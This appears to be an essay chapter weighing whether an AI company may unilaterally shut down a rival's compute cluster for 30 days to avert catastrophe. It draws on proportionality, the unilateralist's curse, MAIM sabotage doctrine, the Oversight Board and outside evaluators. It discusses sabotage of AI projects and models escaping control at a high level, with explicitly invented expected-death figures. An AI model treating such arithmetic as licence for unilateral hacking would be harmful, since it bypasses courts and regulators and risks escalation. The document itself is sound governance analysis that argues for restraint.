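| Withhold its own supply | Something the rival needs from the company | Minutes for cloud access, months for chips | The rival may have another supplier, and chips it already owns keep running |
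| Seek an injunction | A legal claim, and a court with power over the rival | Days for a temporary order | Fear of a future disaster may not amount to a legal claim |
| Ask a state to act | A government that believes the company and can reach the project | Hours to years | The government may disagree, or want the AI for itself |

A government can act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a model. It can also be slow, especially if the rival is abroad and one government has to persuade another. A company worried about a Chinese project could ask Washington to raise it with Beijing. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.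 But a diplomat may wait weeks for an answer, and Beijing may refuse.

When the company compares these times with how long a shutdown takes, it should include the time its engineers spend preparing, though it will want to count only the seconds it takes to send the command. Its lawyers could be drafting a court application while the engineers prepare. If the company had three months to plan Act B, it can't say that it had no time for a process that takes three weeks.

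The company can also try several milder options at once. It could stop providing its own cloud service to the rival on Monday, send its evidence to a regulator that afternoon and be in court by Wednesday. Assuming that it must try them one after another would make the milder route look much slower than it needs to be.

The need for secrecy is a better reason for skipping some of them. A warning or a published report would alert the rival, which could then copy its model to a cluster that the company doesn't know about. But the need for secrecy also favours going to a judge, because a company with a legal claim can often get a temporary order without alerting the other side first, as Microsoft did against the Waledac botnet.

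The company could also protect the people at risk, by repairing the software that a rival's AI might attack or helping hospitals keep working without their computers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion of July 2026 by defending its own systems. Defence leaves everyone else's property alone, but it works only against some dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on it, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to attack with than to defend against.

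### How necessity can lead to an authority

Three of the options in the table go through a regulator, a court or a state, each of which already has authority. If one of these options can halt the project in time, necessity requires the company to use it, even without a separate rule that companies need authority.

A court order shutting down the same cluster for the same 30 days would work as well as Act B, even on Barak's strict rule. It would also do less harm. The rival would get a hearing, perhaps after the fact, and could recover its losses if the company was wrong. Other developers would have less reason to fear that someone will break into their machines next. Act B is therefore unnecessary whenever a court can act as quickly and reliably as the company.

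A reductivist, who thinks the company needs no official role to defend other people, can accept all of this. On that view, the court is only a better means of defending them, and the company may abandon a means that doesn't work. Suppose a regulator studies the evidence and decides that the project is safe enough to continue. For the reductivist, the regulator has then failed as a means, and the company may move on to the next one. On the authority-first view, the company has to respect the regulator's decision unless it is plainly mistaken.

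Necessity is therefore an unreliable basis for authority. A company relying on it must go to a public body that is likely to agree and act quickly, but may bypass one that is slow or unpersuaded. This is also when the company will most want to act alone. The rule of last resort is somewhat stricter, because the company would at least have to ask.

### The balance in invented numbers

If no milder means would work, the company has to show that Act B does more good than harm. When lives are at risk, a common way to compare the two is by expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance that they will. Nobody knows the real chances, so the ones used here are invented.

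Say the rival's project has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths.

If Act B lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points, from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, it saves

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation.

Almost any damage to property looks small beside this. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) mentions a Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates that costs $30 billion. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, 800,000 lives are worth $8 trillion. If the company demolished the whole data centre while it was empty, the loss would be less than half a per cent of the benefit.

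So the calculation gives the company very little reason to choose a milder act. It may even favour Act C, the lasting ability to disable any cluster anywhere. Suppose Act C let the company lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, saving 40 million lives in expectation. It could then cause 10 million deaths in expectation and still look far better than Act B. When the stakes are this large, the balance step tends to favour whichever act lowers the risk most, which will often be the broadest.

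A different large risk can reverse the result. Suppose that the rival's cluster is abroad and Act B has a 0.1 per cent chance of provoking a war that kills one billion people. That costs

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives in expectation,

which is 200,000 more than Act B saves. The two sides are equal when the chance of war is 0.08 per cent. A company that put the chance at 0.07 per cent would go ahead, and one that put it at 0.09 per cent would not.

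The same calculation with other inputs gives the following net results, in expected lives saved or lost.

| Fall in extinction risk | No chance of war | 0.01% chance of war | 0.1% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | +8,000,000 | +7,900,000 | +7,000,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | +800,000 | +700,000 | −200,000 |
| 0.001 percentage points | +80,000 | −20,000 | −920,000 |

Nobody has a method for telling a fall of 0.01 percentage points from one of 0.001. If another reckless developer would soon overtake the rival anyway, the real fall could be close to zero. It could also be negative if the shutdown frightens other developers into racing. A company could find reasonable-sounding inputs to support either acting or doing nothing, whichever it already wanted.

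The inputs include moral choices as well as guesses. Some philosophers think the main loss in extinction would be the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries. Counting them could make the benefit of Act B many times larger, but it would add much less to the harm of a war that left survivors, who could rebuild. Someone who counts future people might therefore accept a much higher chance of war.

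Barak's less effective alternatives also matter at this step. Suppose the company could ask the rival's government for a 30-day halt, with an even chance of getting one. Asking would save 400,000 lives in expectation, and a government that halts a project on its own soil is unlikely to start a war over it. If the company can choose only one of the two, it has to compare Act B with asking, not just with doing nothing. This comparison halves the benefit of Act B to 400,000 expected lives, so the act stops being worthwhile once the chance of war exceeds 0.04 per cent, half the earlier figure.

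### How likely a war would be

Most writing on this danger is about governments. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, discusses *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The report argues that a state that tries to dominate AI on its own can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, by anything from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think fear of sabotage would keep any state from trying to dominate AI.

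*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage as a ladder of escalation that includes cyberattacks, tampering with models, and more extreme steps such as destroying data centres or the factories and suppliers behind AI chips. States have sabotaged weapons programmes before, as in the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's. The paper rates the risk of war as "High" in a world that depends on threats of sabotage and "Low" in one where countries agree to a halt. These ratings are its authors' judgments, given without probabilities.

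Act B would be low on this ladder because it is a temporary cyberattack that destroys nothing. This is one place where restraint clearly helps the company. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the CNAS study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while missiles and bombs would carry the greatest risk of escalation. If he is right, 0.1 per cent may be too high for Act B, and at 0.01 per cent the invented calculation comes out in its favour again.

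But the country that suffers the shutdown may see it differently. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, responded to the CNAS study by calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The editorial was about military strikes, and an angry editorial is poor evidence of what a government would do. Still, if a think tank's discussion of the idea provoked this response, an actual shutdown would presumably provoke a stronger one.

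Mazarr, who works at the research organisation RAND, thinks a stand-off based on sabotage would be very unstable. No clear threshold separates a tolerable project from an intolerable one, and each side would have poor information about the other's progress. He and two colleagues had earlier warned that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. A shutdown by a private company would make this worse. If an American company turned off a Chinese cluster, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had asked it to and whether a larger attack would soon follow. Even if the company knew the shutdown would last 30 days, Beijing would have only the company's word for it.

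The company could reduce this danger by telling both governments in advance. Either government might then tell the company to stop.

Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing outages in the region. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate site but did not strike it. These attacks show that a government may treat commercial data centres as targets, but they are little evidence of how a government would respond if a foreign company switched one off for a month.

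Leaving the project alone also carries some risk of war. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that building superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, so the tension comes from the technology and not only from threats of sabotage. The company should therefore count only the risk that Act B adds. If the chance of war is 0.05 per cent without the shutdown and 0.1 per cent with it, Act B adds 500,000 expected deaths, which is 300,000 fewer than it prevents. This reasoning also gives the company an incentive to exaggerate the danger of doing nothing.

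Mazarr would also question the other half of the calculation, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one side gains complete control. If so, a company will seldom be able to identify a month when halting one cluster would prevent a catastrophe, and milder means will have more time to work. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want states to deter conflict by making their AI industries more resilient. These are milder means for governments, and a private shutdown could undermine them, since a country's promise not to attack is worth less if its own companies may attack anyway.

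CNAS advises American officials to use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. This suggests even a government with intelligence agencies and military planners has not settled how it would judge such a case. A company would have to settle this with fewer sources of information.

If the rival is in the company's own country, the risk of war is much smaller, since no foreign government would take the shutdown as an attack. Act B then looks better when the harm is weighed, but it looks less necessary, because the company can go to its own courts and regulators, which have power over the rival. If the rival is abroad, the milder means are slower and less certain, so Act B looks more necessary, but the risk of war is greater.

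### Whether rights belong on the scales

Some critics think the balance step is a mistake even when the numbers are good. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that balancing assumes every interest can be measured on a common scale. He thought it looks neutral and exact but lets judges avoid the moral argument about what a right protects people from. If a right is just another interest to be balanced, a large enough opposing interest can always outweigh it. One of his examples is a European Court of Human Rights case about Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics in the Tyrol. The Court weighed the Catholics' feelings against the film-makers' freedom, but Tsakyrakis thought those feelings shouldn't have counted at all.

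The expected-deaths calculation is a good example of what he disliked. It counts the rival's right to run its own machines only as the price of a data centre. It leaves out the fact that a competitor made the decision, and the position of every other developer who might be halted next. It also assumes the company may gamble with a billion lives as long as the average result is good.

Kai Möller, a legal theorist who defends proportionality, replied to critics of this kind in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012). He distinguished weighing interests by quantity from balancing as moral reasoning, which means considering every relevant reason and arguing about which should prevail. A judge can do this without a common unit of measurement, and can conclude that some reasons shouldn't count. On this account, the mistake is to treat balancing as arithmetic, and a judge who did the balance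 step properly would have to discuss the rival's rights and the bystanders' lack of a say.

The reply is convincing as a defence of courts, which have to resolve conflicts between rights somehow, but it doesn't restore much of a limit on the company. If the rival's right is a reason to be weighed against others, even a serious one, many people will think that 800,000 lives outweigh a month's use of some computers. The right would stop the company only if no ordinary benefit could override it, and even people who believe in such rights often make an exception for catastrophes.

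The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, another defender of balancing, has a rule that takes some account of doubtful estimates. As Bilchitz quotes it, the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain the premises behind it must be. Act C would then need very solid evidence, and a guess about half a percentage point would not be enough. Act B would need less, because it takes so little from the rival. This fits the version of the graduated view on which a smaller act needs weaker evidence. But the rule helps the company only if Act B is a light interference. If the shutdown could start a war, it also endangers the lives of a billion people, and the company would need much better evidence than if the only harm were the loss of one month's computing.

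## Whether a company can judge its own necessity

A demand for strong evidence restrains a company only if someone else decides whether the evidence is strong enough. When courts apply the proportionality test, an official gives reasons, an opponent challenges them, and a judge with nothing to gain decides. If a company carries out Act B, the 30-day shutdown of one rival cluster, on its own judgment, it takes all three roles. It describes the danger, decides whether a warning letter would have worked, and weighs the rival's losses against the lives it hopes to save.

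The necessity test can still help a company judge its own decision. An executive who works through it honestly may notice that nobody has asked a court for an order, or that a ten-day halt would work as well as a thirty-day one. But the test is better at catching carelessness than sincere or profitable mistakes.

### When any of ten companies can act

Sincere mistakes matter more as more companies become able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each person can do something that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently whether the act would help. If it would do harm, most of them may see that, but it will still happen if one of them wrongly judges that it would help. Their examples include the introduction of rabbits to Australia.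 Many people could have introduced them and hadn't, but in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that they could do little harm.

In their model, an act has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error. Each person acts if the estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, there is some probability *p* that a given person's error is large enough to make the act look good. If *N* people can act, the chance that at least one of them wrongly does so is

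1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose ten companies could each carry out Act B against the same harmless project, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly seeing an emergency. The chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent.

Every company is right 95 per cent of the time, yet the harmless project has a two-in-five chance of losing its cluster. If at least two companies have to agree, the cases in which exactly one is mistaken drop out:

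1 − 0.95^10 − (10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9) ≈ 9 per cent.

Requiring agreement also means missing some real emergencies. If each company has a 60 per cent chance of recognising one, at least two of the ten will almost certainly do so. If the signs are subtle and each company has only a 20 per cent chance, requiring two to agree lowers the chance that the group acts from 89 per cent to 62 per cent.

These figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently, but they might read the same flawed report or test the rival's model with the same faulty software. The table keeps each company's chance of error at 5 per cent but varies how much of that error is shared. In the middle row, there is a 2 per cent chance that one false alarm misleads all ten companies, and the rest of each company's error is independent.

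| How the errors are related | At least one company is wrong | At least two are wrong | At least three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Partly shared | 28% | 6% | 2% |
| Fully shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors make a wrongful shutdown by a lone company less likely, but they also make agreement between companies weaker evidence that a shutdown is justified. If all ten companies rely on the same report, a second company's approval adds no evidence. In the middle row, even unanimous agreement leaves a 2 per cent chance of error. A shutdown tool that needs several keyholders' signatures would have the same problem if all the keyholders get their information from the company.

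Bostrom and colleagues also explain how a careful person could allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Auction winners have often overestimated the prize's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a company's decision to act makes a difference only if none of the others has acted, which suggests that they judged the danger to be smaller. In one version of the model, with a typical error of 1, a person who alone can act should do so if they estimate the net value of acting to be above 0, but if four people can act, each should wait until their estimate reaches about 1.

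A company might answer that the others haven't seen its evidence, perhaps because an engineer left the rival and told only this company what happened there. That is a good reason not to treat the others' silence as disagreement, but also a reason to show them the evidence. If they still see no emergency, the company should be much less confident that there is one.

### Whose agreement should count

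Sharing evidence may not settle the matter, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They could follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or act only if they think such a vote would support it. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", since none of these options requires anyone to change their mind about the danger.

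This supports the authority-first view, on which standing to act is a separate condition, but for a practical reason. A company should defer because a group of companies that each trust their own judgment will act wrongly too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) compare this reasoning to Raz's test for authority, which also depends on whether people would do better by deferring.

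Deferring to national law works less well when the rival is abroad. Each country may then decide whether to let its companies halt foreign projects, and the most permissive country will determine the outcome for everyone.

A vote among the companies able to carry out Act B would have a different flaw. A company that thought private shutdowns were a bad idea would probably never have built the tool, so most voters would have favoured the idea from the start. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that everyone affected might deserve a vote. The 2013 version adds that the principle could help groups that are already too powerful, such as mafia bosses who keep a cartel together by deferring to one another. Developers voting on which competitors to shut down might resemble such a cartel.

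The main objection to the principle comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues, stresses that paper's admission that the historical record may favour people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good.

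Ellsberg's example gives little support to Act B. He gave the public information and left others to decide what to do about the war. The closest equivalent for a company would be to publish its evidence against the rival.

The company's better reply is that the rival is also acting alone. If nine out of ten developers think an experiment is reckless and the tenth runs it anyway, the tenth is relying on its own optimistic estimate of something that affects everyone. Under the principle of conformity, the tenth should stop, but it doesn't follow that any one of the other nine should make it stop. The nine do have a good reason to ask for a public body that can.

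Choosing a narrower act makes mistakes less harmful but may make them more frequent. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for acts that people can undo, though people may still waste effort and resources undoing each other's acts. A wrongful Act B therefore does less damage than a wrongful permanent shutdown. But a company that thinks a 30-day halt does little harm may act on weaker evidence, as one version of the graduated view allows. If this raises each company's chance of error from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of the ten companies acts wrongly rises from 40 to 65 per cent.

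### A judge who gains from the verdict

The calculation so far assumes that the companies care only about the common good. But a company gains when its rival loses a month, because it may win customers, hire away the rival's worried staff or release its own model first. Even honest executives will be biased if they read alarming reports about the rival a little more carefully than reassuring ones.

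Bias of this kind is a separate problem from the curse. The 2013 paper points out that if people tend to overestimate the value of an act, even the only person able to act may wrongly go ahead. A second company's approval won't necessarily help, because every other developer may also gain from the shutdown. If bias raises each company's chance of error to 10 per cent, two or more of the ten will be wrong at once in about 26 per cent of cases, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Approval from a hospital association or a university would be more reassuring than approval from another competitor.

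A company could also reduce what it gains from the halt, either by pausing its own comparable project for the same 30 days or by handing over to its rival whatever it earned from the delay. Either would be good evidence of sincerity, though a sincere company may still be wrong. A company that refused both would have trouble explaining why a danger to everyone justified closing its competitor's cluster but not pausing its own.

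### A company that adopted the human rights test

The fullest attempt by a company to judge itself by human rights standards is the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) created to review its decisions to remove posts or suspend users. The background is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which aren't legally binding on companies, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in, even where national law doesn't require it. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that social media companies base their content rules on human rights law.

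The Board uses a three-part version of the proportionality test, which comes from the treaty protecting freedom of expression. The parts are legality, a legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality taken together. The Board takes legality to mean that the rule must be clear enough for users to know what it forbids.

The Oversight Board's best-known case concerns Donald Trump. Facebook suspended him indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd of his supporters attacked the US Capitol. According to Engadget, Facebook itself referred the case to the Board two weeks later and drafted the questions it wanted answered. The Board ruled on 5 May. DAC Beachcroft's *Facebook Oversight Board’s decision regarding President Trump’s account suspension* (2021) reports that the Board found the suspension "necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others".

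The Oversight Board didn't accept the length of the suspension. Its case summary in *Former President Trump's suspension* calls the indefinite penalty "indeterminate and standardless". Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend a user for a fixed period or close the account for good. In its press release, the Oversight Board (2021) said Facebook had invented a new penalty that gave the company "total discretion" over when to lift it. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty under its ordinary rules. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years (Access Now, *Facebook Oversight Board*, 2021).

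On one reading, the test constrained a powerful company by making Facebook give reasons and replace an open-ended penalty with one that had an end date. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. Chatham House's *Facebook's power under scrutiny as Trump ban upheld* (2021) recalls early doubts about whether a body funded by Facebook could properly hear appeals, but points out that the body had now issued a reasoned decision that went partly against the company.

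On the other reading, the test made private power look like public power. Soave (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Initial Suspension of Trump*, notes that the company chose the Board's 20 members. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions about the case and part of two others. A court could have ordered it to answer. The legal scholar evelyn douek has argued that human rights law is often too open-ended to determine what platforms should do, so they can adopt its language, and gain some of its legitimacy, without changing much. Facebook's response gives this reading some support. Clegg (2021), writing for the company in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, called its decision "necessary and right" and said it was pleased that the Board had recognized this.

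Both readings are partly right, because they concern different questions. The Board limited how Facebook used its power but took for granted that Facebook could suspend a head of state. The legality step shows this best. In a human rights court, legality requires a law made by somebody other than the police. The "law" the Board applied was Facebook's own rulebook, which Facebook could rewrite. A company could pass this version of the step by publishing a policy on shutting down dangerous clusters and then following it.

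The case is also closer to Act A, the refusal to supply or serve, than to Act B. Trump had an account on Facebook's own service and had accepted its terms, whereas a rival developer usually hasn't agreed to any terms with the company trying to stop it. Similarly, the Guiding Principles ask a company to use whatever leverage it has over its business partners to prevent harm, and to consider ending the relationship if that fails. This could support a chipmaker that stopped supplying a reckless customer, but it doesn't give any company the right to break into a stranger's machines.

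The official commentary on the Guiding Principles also says that a company can't legitimately be both the subject of a complaint and the only one deciding its outcome. If the complaint needs a ruling, an independent third party should make it. A company that followed the Guiding Principles would therefore need to find an outside judge for Act B quickly. The Board ruled almost four months after Facebook suspended Trump. At that pace, a 30-day shutdown would have ended almost three months before the ruling.

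### Review before and after

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) design a scheme to govern military action by states against harms that are neither happening nor imminent. Most of the harms feared from a rival's unfinished AI project are of this kind. Buchanan and Keohane think preventive force can be justified, but only within a system of rules that protects vulnerable countries from unjustified attack without making it too risky to wait.

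Their scheme holds states to account both before and after they use force. A state must first present its case to an international body and agree to a later review. Afterwards, an impartial body compares the state's claims with what turned out to be true. A state that exaggerated the danger or used too much force faces penalties. States that opposed the action are accountable too, so a government can't block a justified intervention for selfish reasons without consequences.

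Lee disputed their argument in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005). One reason to doubt it is that a good procedure makes a mistake less likely but doesn't change the fact that the target hasn't attacked anyone yet. Reductivists, who judge a halt by the ordinary rules of defence between private persons, would still ask what the target had done to lose its rights.

For a company, the scheme's appeal lies in the penalties. Suppose a month's lead over the rival is worth $500 million, and reviewers would detect a wrongful shutdown half the time. The penalty must exceed $1 billion for a purely selfish company to expect to lose money by acting. A penalty of that size would discourage a greedy company, but it would do much less to stop one that sincerely believed it was saving millions of lives, which is the kind of company the unilateralist's curse describes. It might also deter a company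 that was right to act.

Reviewers would also struggle to establish what would have happened without the shutdown. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search for the weapons that the United States had warned about, and they found no stockpiles. But if a company halts a project and no disaster follows, that doesn't show whether the danger was real. Reviewers would need to test the rival's model and read its training records. Restraint helps here because Act B leaves the machines and data intact for them to examine, whereas melting the chips would destroy the best evidence for or against the company.

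When time is short, the law sometimes allows the review to come entirely afterwards. A police officer who hears screams may enter a house without a warrant and justify it to a judge later. But the officer already has a legal power to act in emergencies, and the judge checks whether she used it properly. The later review that Buchanan and Keohane propose also belongs to a system that states join in advance. If no such system exists for AI, a company that acts first and then invites a review is asking to be judged by rules it chose itself.

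A credible review would need at least the following:

- Reviewers whom someone other than the company appointed, before anyone knew which project would be halted.
- Access to the company's internal messages as well as to the rival's model, since the reviewers have to find out what the company knew and what it hoped to gain.
- The power to end the shutdown within days, instead of only criticising it once it is over.
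- Money that the company has already set aside for the rival and for bystanders, such as a hospital that rented time on the cluster.
- A penalty for wrongful shutdowns on top of the compensation.

Compensation alone is not enough, because a rich company could decide that a month's lead is worth the money. Some losses, such as a patient's health or a developer's lead, are also hard to make up for with money.

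Meeting all five conditions would make the company's decision easier to correct, but it wouldn't make it a public decision. If a legislature or a treaty set up the review and allowed companies to act first in certain emergencies, the company would have limited prior authority, and the review would keep it within those limits. Without such a law, the company would still be acting on its own authority, though more responsibly than a company that answers to nobody.

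Developers could also create some authority by agreement. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane consider letting states consent in advance to outside intervention under stated conditions. Similarly, ten developers could sign a contract allowing an independent panel to halt any of them for up to 30 days if, for example, a model escaped its developer's control. A signatory would have little basis for objecting that the panel had no standing. But the developers who most worried the others might refuse to sign, and the contract would give nobody a right to halt them.

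### What the evaluators of 2026 can check

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would examine its work with roughly an employee's access (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would do the same. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks in a similar way.

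The evaluators' job concerns the company's own conduct. Amodei says they verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they assess the company's models, safety practices and risk management.

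None of this clearly covers a decision to halt another developer's project. Evaluators with that much access might notice a company building a tool to disable its rivals' clusters, and might be free to publish what they saw. If the company had a written policy on such shutdowns, they could check whether it followed the policy. But neither company has promised to ask evaluators before acting against another developer, and the reported terms give evaluators no power to forbid it.

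The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September, has the same limit. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement asks companies to adopt internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The companies also agree to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". A company that deliberately used its model to disable a rival's cluster would intend the hacking, so the wording doesn't clearly rule out Act B, although criminal law usually does.

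In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. These principles cover what a developer does with its own systems. Such a law could still make a worried company less tempted to act alone, because it would be more likely to find a public body that could deal with its rival.

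The evaluators' independence also matters if anyone hopes to extend their role. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. An evaluator who depends on a company's business would be a poor judge of whether that company needed to shut down a competitor.

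OpenAI was further behind. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors. The company had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

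Evaluators may be more useful inside the rival than inside the company that wants to act. If independent experts already work at the rival, they can examine the model that worries others and publish a warning. This would give the company better evidence than rumours and might make a break-in unnecessary. The evidence would still be imperfect. Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often fail to predict how a model will behave outside the test. This approach also would not help with a rival that has never let evaluators in, and a careless developer is more likely than most to have kept them out.
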